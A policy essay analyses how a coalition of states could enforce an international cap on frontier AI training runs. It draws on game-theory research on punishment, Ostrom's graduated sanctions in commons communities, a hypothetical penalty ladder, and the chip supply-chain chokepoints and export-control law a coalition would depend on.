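The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986 that groups could sustain a norm with a metanorm, under which members also punish anyone who fails to punish a violator. The strong version of certification works this way, because a country that keeps trading with the violator loses its own certificate. In the nineteen-state example, the loss of 4 units also enforces a metanorm.

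Members can also avoid the burden of punishing non-punishers, so this rule would need a further rule to enforce it, and so on without end. Sigmund reports that experiments had failed to find evidence of such higher-order punishment. It can also be hard to tell who would refuse to punish. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) explains that when nobody breaks the rule, members willing to punish look exactly like members who are not. A government could promise to impose sanctions, remain in good standing for ten years without a violation, and reveal only at the first violation that it had never meant to act.

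Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd suggested in 2004 that if members of a group regularly help each other at their own expense, they can punish a shirker by withholding help. This saves the punisher money, so nobody has a reason to leave the punishing to others. Sigmund describes an experiment in which players alternated between a public goods game and rounds in which they could give each other gifts or refuse them to those who had not contributed. Players still used some costly punishment, but they used it less, aimed it more accurately at free riders, and achieved more with it.

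States could punish a violator by withholding aid and subsidies. For example, the richer members of a Chips for Peace alliance would save money by ending a violator's subsidized access to AI models. But most of what states could withhold from each other is trade, and a seller that withholds trade loses its profit. Withholding help also doesn't threaten a country that gives far more than it receives.

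Members can also pay for punishment in advance, as citizens pay for a police force before anyone commits a crime. Researchers call this pool punishment, unlike peer punishment, in which individuals pay only when they punish someone. Pool punishment makes second-order free riders easy to spot, because anyone can check who has paid even if nobody has broken the rule. But *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011) points out that those who pay into the pool always earn less than cooperators who don't, because they pay even when there is nobody to punish.

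Sigmund and colleagues showed how damaging this is in 2010, using simulations in which players tended to copy whatever strategy earned the most. As *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (2011) recounts, pool punishers always lost out unless the pool also fined people who contributed to the public good but not to the pool. Simulations in which players deal only with their neighbors gave mixed results. *Phase diagrams* found conditions in which pool punishment could survive without such fines, but *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) concluded that the fines were necessary and had to be large enough.

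Twenty states could each deposit 4 units in a fund. A state that refused to impose sanctions would forfeit its deposit, and the fund could compensate exporters for lost sales, which the MIRI draft does not do. If the fund divided forfeited deposits among the states that had acted, those states would profit from enforcing the rule, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate one another's failures.

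A pooled punishment fund needs someone willing to hold the money over time. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015) notes that models of pool punishment assume a central authority with exclusive control over the incentives, which states lack. It also cites earlier studies in which pools rarely formed in large populations. In the paper's own model, a matching fund that rewarded contributors could start a pool and then disappear once the fines were working. In an AI agreement, the early payments would probably have to come from a few rich states with a strong interest in the cap.

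### Threats to stop cooperating

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they might enforce a duty to punish by threatening to end cooperation. Suppose violations like the one in the example keep occurring, and all nineteen states agree that if any of them ever fails to impose sanctions, they will all stop imposing them permanently. A state that refuses saves 2.5 units on the current violation and loses 6.5 on each later one. Even if it gave each violation only 30 percent of the weight of the one before, it would lose more than it saved by refusing.

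This is an example of what economists call a folk theorem. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) explains that a threat to return permanently to business as usual can sustain full cooperation as long as countries care enough about the future. The result holds for any number of countries, which is a reason to be suspicious of it, since large groups of states often fail to cooperate.

Barrett found the flaw in this threat. Suppose one state refuses, leaving eighteen. If the eighteen carry out their threat, they gain nothing from then on. If they ignore the refusal and keep imposing sanctions on violators, they each gain 6 units every time. Diplomats can meet and reconsider at any time, so they would presumably forgive the state that refused. That state can foresee this, so it has little reason to fear the threat.

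A threat is therefore believable only if the punishers would not prefer to drop it. Economists call an agreement that meets this condition renegotiation-proof. Barrett tested a milder strategy called Getting-Even, under which a country cooperates unless it has defected less often than any of the others. After one defection, the offender makes amends by cooperating alone for one round while the others defect, and then everyone cooperates again.

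In Barrett's model, a country that cooperates pays a cost *c* and gains *d* for every country that cooperates, including itself. A country that does not cooperate pays nothing and gains *b* for every country that does. During the round of punishment, only the offender cooperates, so each of the others gains *b*. If they forgave the offender at once, all *N* countries would cooperate and each would gain *dN* − *c*. The others prefer to punish, or are at least indifferent, only if *b* ≥ *dN* − *c*. Rearranged, this limits the size of the coalition:

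*N* ≤ (*b* + *c*) / *d*

In the example without a threshold, cooperating means imposing sanctions, *c* is 3, and *b* and *d* are both 0.5, so at most seven states can discipline each other. With nineteen, if one failed to impose sanctions, the other eighteen would each gain 0.5 units by sitting out a round to punish it and 6.5 by forgiving it, so they would forgive. Sanctions by seven states leave a 65 percent chance that the original violation continues. Each of the seven gains only 0.5 units, while each of the twelve that stay out gains 3.5.

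The limit falls as the violation becomes more harmful, because states with more to gain from continued cooperation are quicker to forgive a partner that violates the agreement. If the violation cost each state 20 units instead of 10, *b* and *d* would double to 1 and the limit would fall to four. Barrett's examples range from two countries to 150. In the largest, cooperation costs each country 149 units and brings it 150, a net gain of 1. Barrett concludes that all the world's states can fully sustain an agreement of this kind only when the total gains from it are small.

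Barrett considered letting some countries keep cooperating while the rest punished the offender, which would reduce the losses from punishing. This did not raise the limit, even when the countries could compensate each other. The threshold example is more hopeful. If sanctions need fifteen states and one of the fifteen leaves, the other fourteen gain nothing by continuing, so their threat to stop is believable. Sanctions that fail unless nearly everyone takes part can therefore hold a larger coalition together than sanctions that become slightly more effective with each new member. The state that leaves may still hope that one of the four bystanders will take its place.

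Threats of future punishment also lose force when a relationship is about to end. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proposes that players pay deposits in advance, so they still have something to lose in the final rounds. In the basic version of the scheme, everyone stops contributing after a violation, which also hurts innocent players. If some players keep contributing, the violator still benefits, so deterring it takes a larger reward at the end. AI may be a hard case because a government that expected a forbidden model to give it a permanent lead might treat the current round as the last.

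These limits apply to joining an agreement as well as to keeping it. Barrett also examined a case in which countries always honor the treaties they sign but are free not to sign. With the example's numbers, seven states would again accept a duty to impose sanctions and twelve would stay out. A treaty that deters states from staying out can generally also deter members from cheating, since the worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider. On this account, getting governments to accept a duty to punish would be harder than making them carry it out.

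Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* describes a standard model in which at most three countries join a climate agreement, but notes that actual environmental agreements have 25 members on average. States also tend to comply with the treaties they join, and Barrett recounts a dispute over why. Abram and Antonia Chayes credited a norm that states keep their promises, and thought sanctions were rarely used and seldom effective. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states comply because they avoid agreements that would demand much of them. A cap on frontier AI would demand a great deal of the states that lead the field, so if the second explanation is right, the good compliance seen in past treaties may not carry over to a cap.

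### From students to governments

Neither kind of evidence fits governments exactly. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment punished out of anger, and each punishment cost them a few tokens in sessions that paid about $34 on average. A government that stops chip exports has to answer to the companies and workers who lose business. Its voters may be furious with the violator at first but lose interest before the sanctions work. Harstad leaves altruism and reciprocity out of the analysis because they are harder to observe in "hard-core policymaking" than in daily life.

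The option to punish raised the students' average contributions from 9.3 to 18.0 tokens in Boston and from 8.0 to 13.9 in Chengdu, but these results don't show how Washington or Beijing would respond to a broken AI agreement. The players also had the same tokens and the same power to punish, whereas experiments with unequal players come closer to a coalition confronting a great power. The effect of retaliation probably does carry over to states, because governments know who has punished them, have many ways to hit back, and can see the use of doing so without feeling angry.

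Herrmann and colleagues suggest that informal punishment works best alongside effective courts and police, and does not replace them. If the same is true of states, decentralized enforcement is weakest where no central authority supports it. But a correlation among groups of students is weak evidence about how states behave.

Barrett's model also leaves out much of international politics. Its countries are identical, and each country that joins adds the same amount. Barrett warns against applying the results to other settings without care. Barrett deals mainly with countries that must give up the cooperation they want to protect in order to punish a violator, but members of an AI agreement could keep to the cap and restrict trade with the violator instead. Barrett thinks linking a treaty to trade in this way can make threats credible when they otherwise would not be, and credits trade sanctions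 with deterring countries from free riding outside the Montreal Protocol.

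## Do Ostrom's graduated sanctions work between states?

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom tried to explain how some groups have punished their own members' violations for centuries without relying on a ruler. She studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and what one person takes is no longer available to others. Many scholars had concluded that users would ruin them unless a government took control or divided them into private property. Ostrom found villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation communities in Spain and the Philippines that had looked after theirs for generations, under rules they made and enforced themselves.

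The rules varied too much from place to place to explain this success, so Ostrom identified eight broader "design principles". Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more. Most users have a say in changing the rules, and the monitors are users themselves or answer to them. Penalties are graduated, starting small and increasing for serious or repeated violations. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, outside governments accept their right to organize, and large systems have several layers of organization. Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that a group needs all eight to succeed.

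### Bottles of sake and fines of a few pennies

Ostrom's account of Japan drew on Margaret McKean's study of three villages whose households shared mountain land. The land supplied timber, thatch, animal fodder and fertilizer, and each village set the day when people could start harvesting a particular plant. Most of the villages hired "detectives", who patrolled daily in pairs on horseback. Elsewhere all eligible men took turns, and one village let anybody report an intruder.

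A detective who caught an occasional offender would quietly demand some cash and sake for the detectives to keep. The offender also lost the illegal harvest and any tools and horses, and had to pay the village a fine to get the tools and horses back. The fine could be very low or extremely high, depending on how serious the offense was and how willingly the offender made amends. Villagers occasionally ostracized or even banished someone for the worst offenses.

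Villagers mostly obeyed the rules, but not always. A former detective in the village of Hirano recalled finding thirty people in a closed area, among them the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetable trellises because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village fined them, but asked for a donation to the school instead of the usual sake.

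In Valencia, the farmers on each of the main canals elect a syndic, a chief executive who employs a few guards. For centuries the syndics of seven canals have met on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral to hear disputes over water. They question the parties in public, without lawyers, and rule immediately. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision, but the MIRI draft has no such rule for an accused member of its council.

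When water is scarce, as it usually is, Valencia's farmers open their gates in a fixed order, and each takes as much as the crops need. Nobody knows exactly when their turn will come, so farmers wait near the canal and watch the people ahead of them. They also watch the guards who patrol the canal.

Castellón had a similar system, and its surviving books of fines record 441 in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Two-thirds of offenders appeared only once in a year. The rules authorized heavy fines, but the guards charged a few pennies at most, considering how serious the offense was, the state of the economy and probably what the person could afford.

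Ostrom used the books to estimate how often people cheated. About 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, or about 25,000 in all, and the books record about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8 percent. The guards surely missed some, but even if the true number was four times as high, farmers passed up about 97 percent of their chances. Ostrom took these figures from other scholars' archival work. Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, argues that the standard accounts of Valencia, including Ostrom's, need updating.

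### Why a small first penalty can be enough

A fine of a few pennies would hardly deter a farmer whose crop was dying. To explain why compliance is nevertheless high, Ostrom uses an idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who described most taxpayers' behavior as "quasi-voluntary". They choose to pay when nobody is forcing them, but they know the state can force them if it catches them evading. They keep paying as long as they believe other people pay too and the government keeps its side of the bargain. On this account, irrigators commit to following the rules except in dire emergencies, provided their neighbors do the same.

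In the irrigation communities Ostrom studied, a penalty mainly has to protect farmers' confidence that others are following the rules. When a guard catches a farmer taking water out of turn, the theft stops, and the farmer learns that the guards are likely to catch others who try it, which is a reason to trust the system. Everyone soon hears about the offense, and the farmer has to live among these neighbors for years. A large fine would add little, and it might make someone who normally obeys resentful and less willing to comply. Repeat offenders are more dangerous because they make others wonder why they should obey, so Ostrom expects farmers to raise the penalties for them.

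The villages and canals also reduced the burden of enforcement, which made second-order free-riding less tempting. Japanese detectives drank the sake they collected from rule-breakers. In Castellón the accuser received a third of the fine and the syndic the rest. Farmers who watched their neighbors learned whether others were obeying the rules, and so whether it still made sense to obey them themselves. The records show few false charges or feuds, although paying accusers might have encouraged both. In 1486 one quarrelsome man accused others of theft five times and was himself accused thirteen times, which Ostrom treats as very unusual.

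None of the communities Ostrom had read about or observed used the threat found in folk theorems, to end cooperation for good after a single violation. They were often lenient. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village sneaked onto the commons at night to cut trees larger than the rules allowed. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet, partly out of sympathy and partly because they were confident the problem was temporary and could not really hurt the forest.

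Ostrom also studied the problem in the laboratory, where eight players divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return depended on what everyone put in. The group earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource. Standard theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64, and the players put in even more. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, then let some groups talk, once or repeatedly, and let others penalize each other without talking. Still others talked once and could penalize each other from then on. Their situation is the closest to a treaty, which governments negotiate once and then have to enforce for years. The three researchers concluded that groups can govern themselves without an outside enforcer.

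### How well the principle has held up

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) checked Ostrom's design principles against 91 later studies, from which they extracted 77 individual cases. The studies averaged 3.7 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive).

Thirty-six of the cases contained enough information to test graduated sanctions. Thirteen of the 20 communities with graduated sanctions managed their resource successfully, compared with 4 of the 16 without them. Cox and colleagues call this moderate support. The evidence is far stronger for having monitors who are users or answer to them. Twenty-seven of the 28 communities with such monitors succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 without them. Judging by these cases, users' trust in the people who report violations matters more than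 whether penalties rise in steps.

The comparison cannot show that starting with low fines works better than starting with high ones, because communities without graduated sanctions may have imposed the same heavy fine on everyone or no fines at all. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. One study in the review, of 95 forest communities in India, found that those with guards had worse forests, apparently because villages hired guards once their forests were in poor condition. The evidence on graduated sanctions could be misleading in the same way if the communities that manage to agree on a scale of fines are the ones that already get along well.

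The review describes three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had graduated sanctions in their formal rules. Only one applied them strictly, and it was the only one that managed its forest well. In another of the review's examples, from the Nkayi District of Zimbabwe, people preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus, and the village that was best at sharing water relied on family ties, church groups and savings clubs. Governments have much weaker ties, so the Indian example is probably the better guide to what would happen if twenty states wrote down a scale of penalties and then hesitated to use it.

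### What farmers had that governments lack

Ostrom deliberately chose small cases because the processes she was studying are easier to see in them. Each case involved 50 to 15,000 people in a single country who depended heavily on the resource for their living. She excluded resources whose users could do major harm to outsiders, and a dangerous AI model could cause such harm.

Group size should not be a problem, since twenty governments are fewer than the members of even the smallest of these communities. Governments also expect to deal with one another indefinitely. But mild penalties would be harder to test between states because violations might be rare. A farmer in Castellón had a chance to steal water every two weeks, so the guards could fine someone a few pennies and soon see whether it had worked. A government might attempt a forbidden training run only once in several years. If a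 mild penalty failed, the other nineteen would have little chance to learn from it, and the violator might need only one run to get what it wanted.

The users in Ostrom's long-lived cases did not differ greatly in wealth or skill. More than 80 percent of Valencia's farms cover less than a hectare, and no farmer could defy all the others and still get water. Users who received a small fine could therefore believe that larger ones could follow. The United States or China might accept a small penalty and keep violating the agreement, because it doubted that the coalition would dare to impose a large one. Even in Hirano, the village chose a gentle penalty when leading households broke the rules together, although those households also had a reasonable complaint about the date.

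Easy monitoring matters less here, because the nineteen already know about the violation. But neighbors in a village usually also knew why someone had cheated, so they could fine a desperate farmer less than a greedy one. Inspectors who have counted chips and hours may be certain that a run exceeded the cap and still not know whether the government ordered it or a company miscounted.

Finally, the villages and irrigation communities existed inside states. No outside official enforced their daily rules, but governments accepted the communities' right to make those rules, and the Spanish irrigators lived under local, regional and national jurisdictions. Medieval irrigators in Valencia were ready to fight over water, yet there was far less violence than one might have expected. A farmer who raised an armed gang to avoid a fine would presumably have had to deal with those higher authorities eventually,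 but a government that retaliates against a sanction has no higher authority to fear.

Ostrom thought the local findings could still help at larger scales. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, which Ostrom wrote with Michael McGinnis, argues that many local and global problems are alike in substance and that the users of a shared resource face the same underlying choice at either scale. It adds that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation. The similarity between scales is a good reason to look for similar principles, but it does not show that a particular penalty will work on a government.

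Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, examines how each of Ostrom's eight principles applies to problems such as climate change. Stern thinks graduated sanctions are probably as important globally as locally, but harder to apply because the parties live under different legal and political systems and may live in different centuries. People who manage a local fishery can learn from their mistakes because the fish come back within a few years. Carbon dioxide warms the planet for at least a thousand years, so the world can't undo a mistake and try again. A forbidden AI model might be similar, since its owner could copy it and nobody could be sure of recovering every copy. Stern nevertheless concludes that Ostrom's principles, once modified and extended, remain largely valid for global resources and for the risks of emerging technologies.

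### A penalty ladder for the twenty states

Suppose the twenty states set their cap at 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, and adopt the following scale of penalties. The days count from when the other nineteen agree that one member has broken the cap. The steps and dates are invented, but a real coalition would probably want at least this long to consult and prepare.

| Day | What the nineteen do | How the violator can stop the next step |
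|---|---|---|
| 0 | Notify the violator and ask it to pause the run | Pause and explain within five days |
| 5 | Make it pay for resident inspectors and suspend its vote | Let the inspectors confirm that the run has stopped |
| 14 | Stop selling it AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Delete the model under inspection |
| 45 | Cut off foreign AI models and cloud computing, and raise tariffs on other goods | Delete the model and accept tighter monitoring |
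| 120 | Expel it and restrict most trade | Negotiate its return |

The training would take this long at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for H100 chips, with the work divided perfectly among them.

| Size of run | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (the cap) | A little over 1 day | About 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ (ten times the cap) | About 12 days | A little over 1 day |
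| 10²⁶ (a hundred times the cap) | Nearly 4 months | About 12 days |

Real runs take longer because chips spend time waiting for one another, but chips newer than the H100 would shorten them. Even if the nineteen agreed on the violation the day the run began, a violator with 10,000 chips could finish a model ten times the cap on day 12. By then it would have lost its vote and paid for some inspectors, but the chip ban would still be two days away. With 100,000 chips, it could reach a hundred times the cap in the same period. The richest violators, who can build the most dangerous models, would therefore be the most able to finish before the harsher sanctions began.

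A violator with 10,000 chips would need until about day 117 to reach a hundred times the cap. Before then, it would face the chip ban, the tariffs and the loss of foreign AI models, and the nineteen would have time to negotiate. But the violator could keep training on the chips it already owns, and losing foreign cloud computing would interrupt the run only if part of the training took place abroad.

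The first penalty could be small in Ostrom's cases because the monitor could stop the violation first. A Japanese village detective took the offender's tools, horse and harvest before anyone discussed the size of the fine. A guard in Castellón who caught someone stealing water could end the theft on the spot. Nineteen governments cannot enter a data center to stop a violation without using force, so a mild first penalty leaves the violation in progress.

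The ladder might still deter a government that looked ahead to day 120 before starting the run. That government would have to believe that the nineteen would keep escalating after the run finished, and it would weigh months of sanctions against the benefits of a model it already had. By then, some of the nineteen would probably want access to the model. The threat would be more convincing if the later steps took effect automatically, as in the strong version of certification, and ended only after inspectors watched the violator delete the model. Even so, the nineteen could not be certain that no copy remained.

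### Where on the ladder to start

The communities Ostrom studied set penalties according to the seriousness and circumstances of an offense and the offender's number of previous offenses. A coalition could do the same by imposing heavier penalties for the worst violations, even on a first offense.

Starting on day 0 of the ladder makes sense for a run that slightly exceeded the cap in a declared data center and stopped when the nineteen asked. The developer may have miscounted, or the government may have understood the rules differently, perhaps by treating two connected runs as separate. A chip ban would punish what was probably a mistake and might lead other members to hide theirs. A request to pause also places almost no burden on the senders, so few of them would leave it to others. If the violator complies, all twenty can see that someone noticed the breach and that the agreement still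 works, just as fines of a few pennies showed irrigators in Castellón.

Starting with a light sanction also helps when a coalition is unsure whether its members will follow through. Governments that have never imposed a sanction together can begin with one they are certain to carry out. If they first announce a trade ban and then fail to agree on imposing it, the next violator will take them less seriously. The Maharashtra communities that had penalties in their rules but didn't use them had roughly this problem.

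The same approach is dangerous if the violator hid the run, built a model far above the cap or refused to pause. A government that hid a training run is unlikely to have made an honest mistake. Each mild step gives it more time to finish, and advance notice of the chip ban lets it stockpile chips. For these cases, the twenty could agree beforehand to stop chip shipments on day 0 and to move the tariffs and the loss of foreign models up to day 2 if the run was still going. A violator with a twelve-day run would then face heavy sanctions for ten of those days. Ten days is a short time for lost trade to hurt, so most of the benefit would have to come from deterring governments that knew about the rule in advance.

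Fast sanctions will sometimes hit a government that did nothing seriously wrong. The coalition can limit the damage by treating the initial halt in chip shipments as a temporary hold. If the government has a good explanation, shipments resume after a week or two and it pays a small penalty or none. The Japanese villages similarly held an offender's horse until the fine arrived, but the nineteen would withhold future chips rather than seize those already in use.

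When a single violation could do irreversible harm, the closest case in Ostrom's book is the Japanese village of Shiwa during a severe drought. Anyone could steal water by breaking a dike, and the temptation was so strong that the villagers did not trust even the guards. One theft could do so much damage that catching the thief afterwards would be too late, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes every night and watched one another until the emergency was over. States could do something comparable by keeping inspectors from several countries in every large data center and requiring their approval before a large training run starts. A violator would then have to expel or defy the inspectors before it began training, and the nineteen could impose sanctions at that point without waiting for the run.

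## Can a coalition cut a violator off from chips and AI models?

On day 14 of the penalty ladder, the nineteen governments stop sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the violator. On day 45, they also cut off its access to foreign AI models. Both steps depend on the nineteen controlling enough of the supply to leave the violator short and having the legal power to stop their companies from selling.

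### Who makes AI chips

A company such as Nvidia uses specialized software to design a chip, then sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The foundry's lithography machines use light to print the circuits onto silicon wafers. The finished processor then goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a March 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more on the way to the customer. Some stages, which analysts call chokepoints, have so few suppliers that those suppliers can cut a buyer off.

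Lithography is the narrowest point in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that foundries need for the finest circuits. MacroPolo, a think tank focused on China, says each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. Japanese and American firms make much of the other equipment in a modern chip factory.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates chip fabrication. It had a record 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market researcher TrendForce, cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC, China's leading foundry, had 5.4 percent, Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports. These shares include simple chips for cars and appliances. MacroPolo estimates TSMC's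 share of the most advanced chips at 90 percent.

Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, sell the software engineers need to design complex chips, and MacroPolo found no Chinese alternative for designing the most advanced ones. The biggest designers of AI chips are also American.

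| Stage | Main suppliers | Governments that can stop sales | When a ban would start to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | When the violator next builds or expands a chip factory |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | Within months, if it designs its own chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Within months, if it makes its own AI chips |
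| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys | United States | When it designs its next chip |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia, AMD | United States | At the next delivery |

The timings are rough and assume the violator has no stockpile. Most countries buy finished chips, so a ban on these would affect them almost immediately. A violator with its own factories could replace some of the banned chips, so the coalition would also have to withhold memory and equipment.

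High-bandwidth memory may be the best of these targets. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging by value in 2025. They used only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor wafers, because phones and personal computers need those too. A ban on high-bandwidth memory would therefore hurt the violator's AI developers but largely spare its phone makers, which would make it easier to defend as a proportionate countermeasure than a ban on advanced chips in general.

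All three memory makers were effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI, and big customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. This scarcity makes sanctions cheaper for the countries that impose them, because a memory maker that turned the violator away could sell the same memory to another customer. South Korea would therefore have less reason to leave the ban to others. The advantage would disappear once supply caught up with demand, and it would be much smaller if the violator were the United States, whose companies buy most of the memory.

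### The legal power to stop a sale

Governments usually control exports by requiring a license. Since October 2022 the United States has required one for advanced AI chips going to China, and for years officials refused applications by default, which made the requirement close to a ban. Suppliers also need a license to sell to anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names companies, people and institutions that the department considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. The list includes Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips.

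The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control goods that foreign companies make abroad using American technology, software or equipment. In December 2024 the Commerce Department widened the rule to cover foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip, and counted every chip made with American machines as American in origin. CSIS concludes that effectively every chip on Earth meets that definition. The United States can therefore forbid a South Korean company to ship such equipment from South Korea to China, whether or not the South Korean government agrees.

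American allies have much weaker export control powers. None of the allies CSIS surveyed has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and only Taiwan has anything close to the American China-wide controls on advanced chips. Japan's list of restricted buyers covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses. The European Union (EU) has no such list, so it has to use its sanctions laws against particular companies.

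These gaps exist because the allies built their systems around international arrangements to stop the spread of weapons. The broadest is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on a common list of sensitive goods. Adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take three years. The founding document also rules out controls aimed at a particular state, so Wassenaar could not authorize a ban on one country for breaking an AI agreement.

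Allied governments can still add items to their own export control lists. In 2023 the Netherlands added chipmaking equipment under an EU rule that allows controls for public security, and Japan did the same under a 1949 trade law. CSIS therefore warns against blaming weak allied controls on weak laws alone, since the allies' willingness to act also matters.

Companies can also get around narrow controls. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licenses for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where the Japanese rules did not apply. The nineteen could have the same trouble if they banned exports from their own territory but let their companies supply the violator from factories elsewhere. They would need laws that cover foreign subsidiaries and let them act against a named country. The strong version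 of certification would require them to pass these laws before anyone broke the cap.

### CoCom and the Toshiba affair

The longest-running attempt to coordinate such controls was CoCom, the Cold War committee that O'Keefe took as a model for Chips for Peace. The United States and its allies founded it in 1949 and dissolved it in 1994. CoCom had no treaty and no power over its members. Delegates met in Paris and agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, which each government enforced under its own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, but any other member could veto it.

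In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold a Soviet shipyard milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The sellers got a Japanese export license by describing the machines as a simpler model that CoCom allowed. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and police made arrests only in 1987, after heavy American pressure.

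CoCom could not penalize either country. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading arm. In 1988, the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and, with some exceptions, barred their parent companies from American government contracts. Japan also raised its penalties for illegal exports, but the Soviet Union kept the machines.

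This was a kind of decentralized enforcement, and it changed behavior. But the pressure came mostly from one member with an enormous market, and the penalties fell on companies whose governments were willing to see them punished. CoCom never had to punish a member government that deliberately broke the rules and intended to keep breaking them, which is the problem the nineteen face.

### Eleven months to close a gap

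The United States imposed its October 2022 controls alone. An American official told Reuters that the controls would lose effectiveness over time if allies did not follow. The Netherlands and Japan reached an informal understanding with Washington and announced their plans for equipment controls in March 2023. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned that the Dutch decision would have consequences.

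Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, nearly eleven months after the American controls. Chinese firms used the time to stock up. China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months a year earlier. The violator in the example could finish a run ten times over the cap in twelve days, so a coalition that took eleven months to agree would punish the violator only after the run was finished.

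The allied controls were also weaker. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, told the Senate in February 2023 that the allies would not restrict their citizens' work for advanced Chinese chip factories, blacklist particular buyers, or block supplies for making chipmaking equipment inside China. Japanese and Dutch firms could therefore keep selling some things that their American competitors could not.

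The American controls also had a gap, which let Nvidia sell China slightly slower chips designed to fall below the limits. The Commerce Department later judged these chips nearly as good for training AI and tightened the rules in October 2023. A coalition that defined forbidden chips too exactly would invite the same workaround, so the nineteen would do better to ban whole categories and let officials add new products quickly.

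### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, the newest coalition of chip suppliers, in December 2025. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026), it aims to bring trusted partners together to compete with China on the supply chains that AI depends on. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, presented it at the Hudson Institute as part of winning an AI race. The EU joined on June 25, 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) emphasizes secure supplies and business opportunities.

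By then Pax Silica had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean thinks it is the best available group for its purpose but acknowledges that it had produced few tangible results and that critics call it non-binding and unfocused. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reports that Helberg told members at the June summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". That position fits poorly with imposing an embargo, which the group might one day have to do.

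On November 15, 2026, the United States, Britain, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration. The ten agreed on how to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, called for stronger enforcement of national rules that protect them, and proposed five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The Netherlands and Taiwan, which host ASML and TSMC, were not among the first signatories. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) explains that the declaration is political and does not by itself create tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. China still reacted with hostility, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026)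 accused the signatories of building an exclusive circle and blockading the AI supply chain.

None of these arrangements exists to punish breaches of an AI agreement. CoCom and the October 2022 controls were meant to hold back rivals, and Pax Silica responds to both the current rivalry with China and worries about secure supplies. There is no cap on training that China could respect to get the chip controls lifted, so the controls give it no reason to limit its training. A coalition also cannot threaten to take away chips that it already refuses to sell, though it could offer to resume sales in return for compliance.

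Some of the coalition's existing work could still help with enforcement. A pilot project called Pax Pass is meant to speed trusted shipments of AI supplies through Panama and verify cargoes. Bean notes that its tracking data could help enforce export controls on AI chips. The working groups could also give officials practice in sharing lists of suspicious buyers. But members would first have to agree on a rule and on the penalty for breaking it.

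### What the controls have done to China

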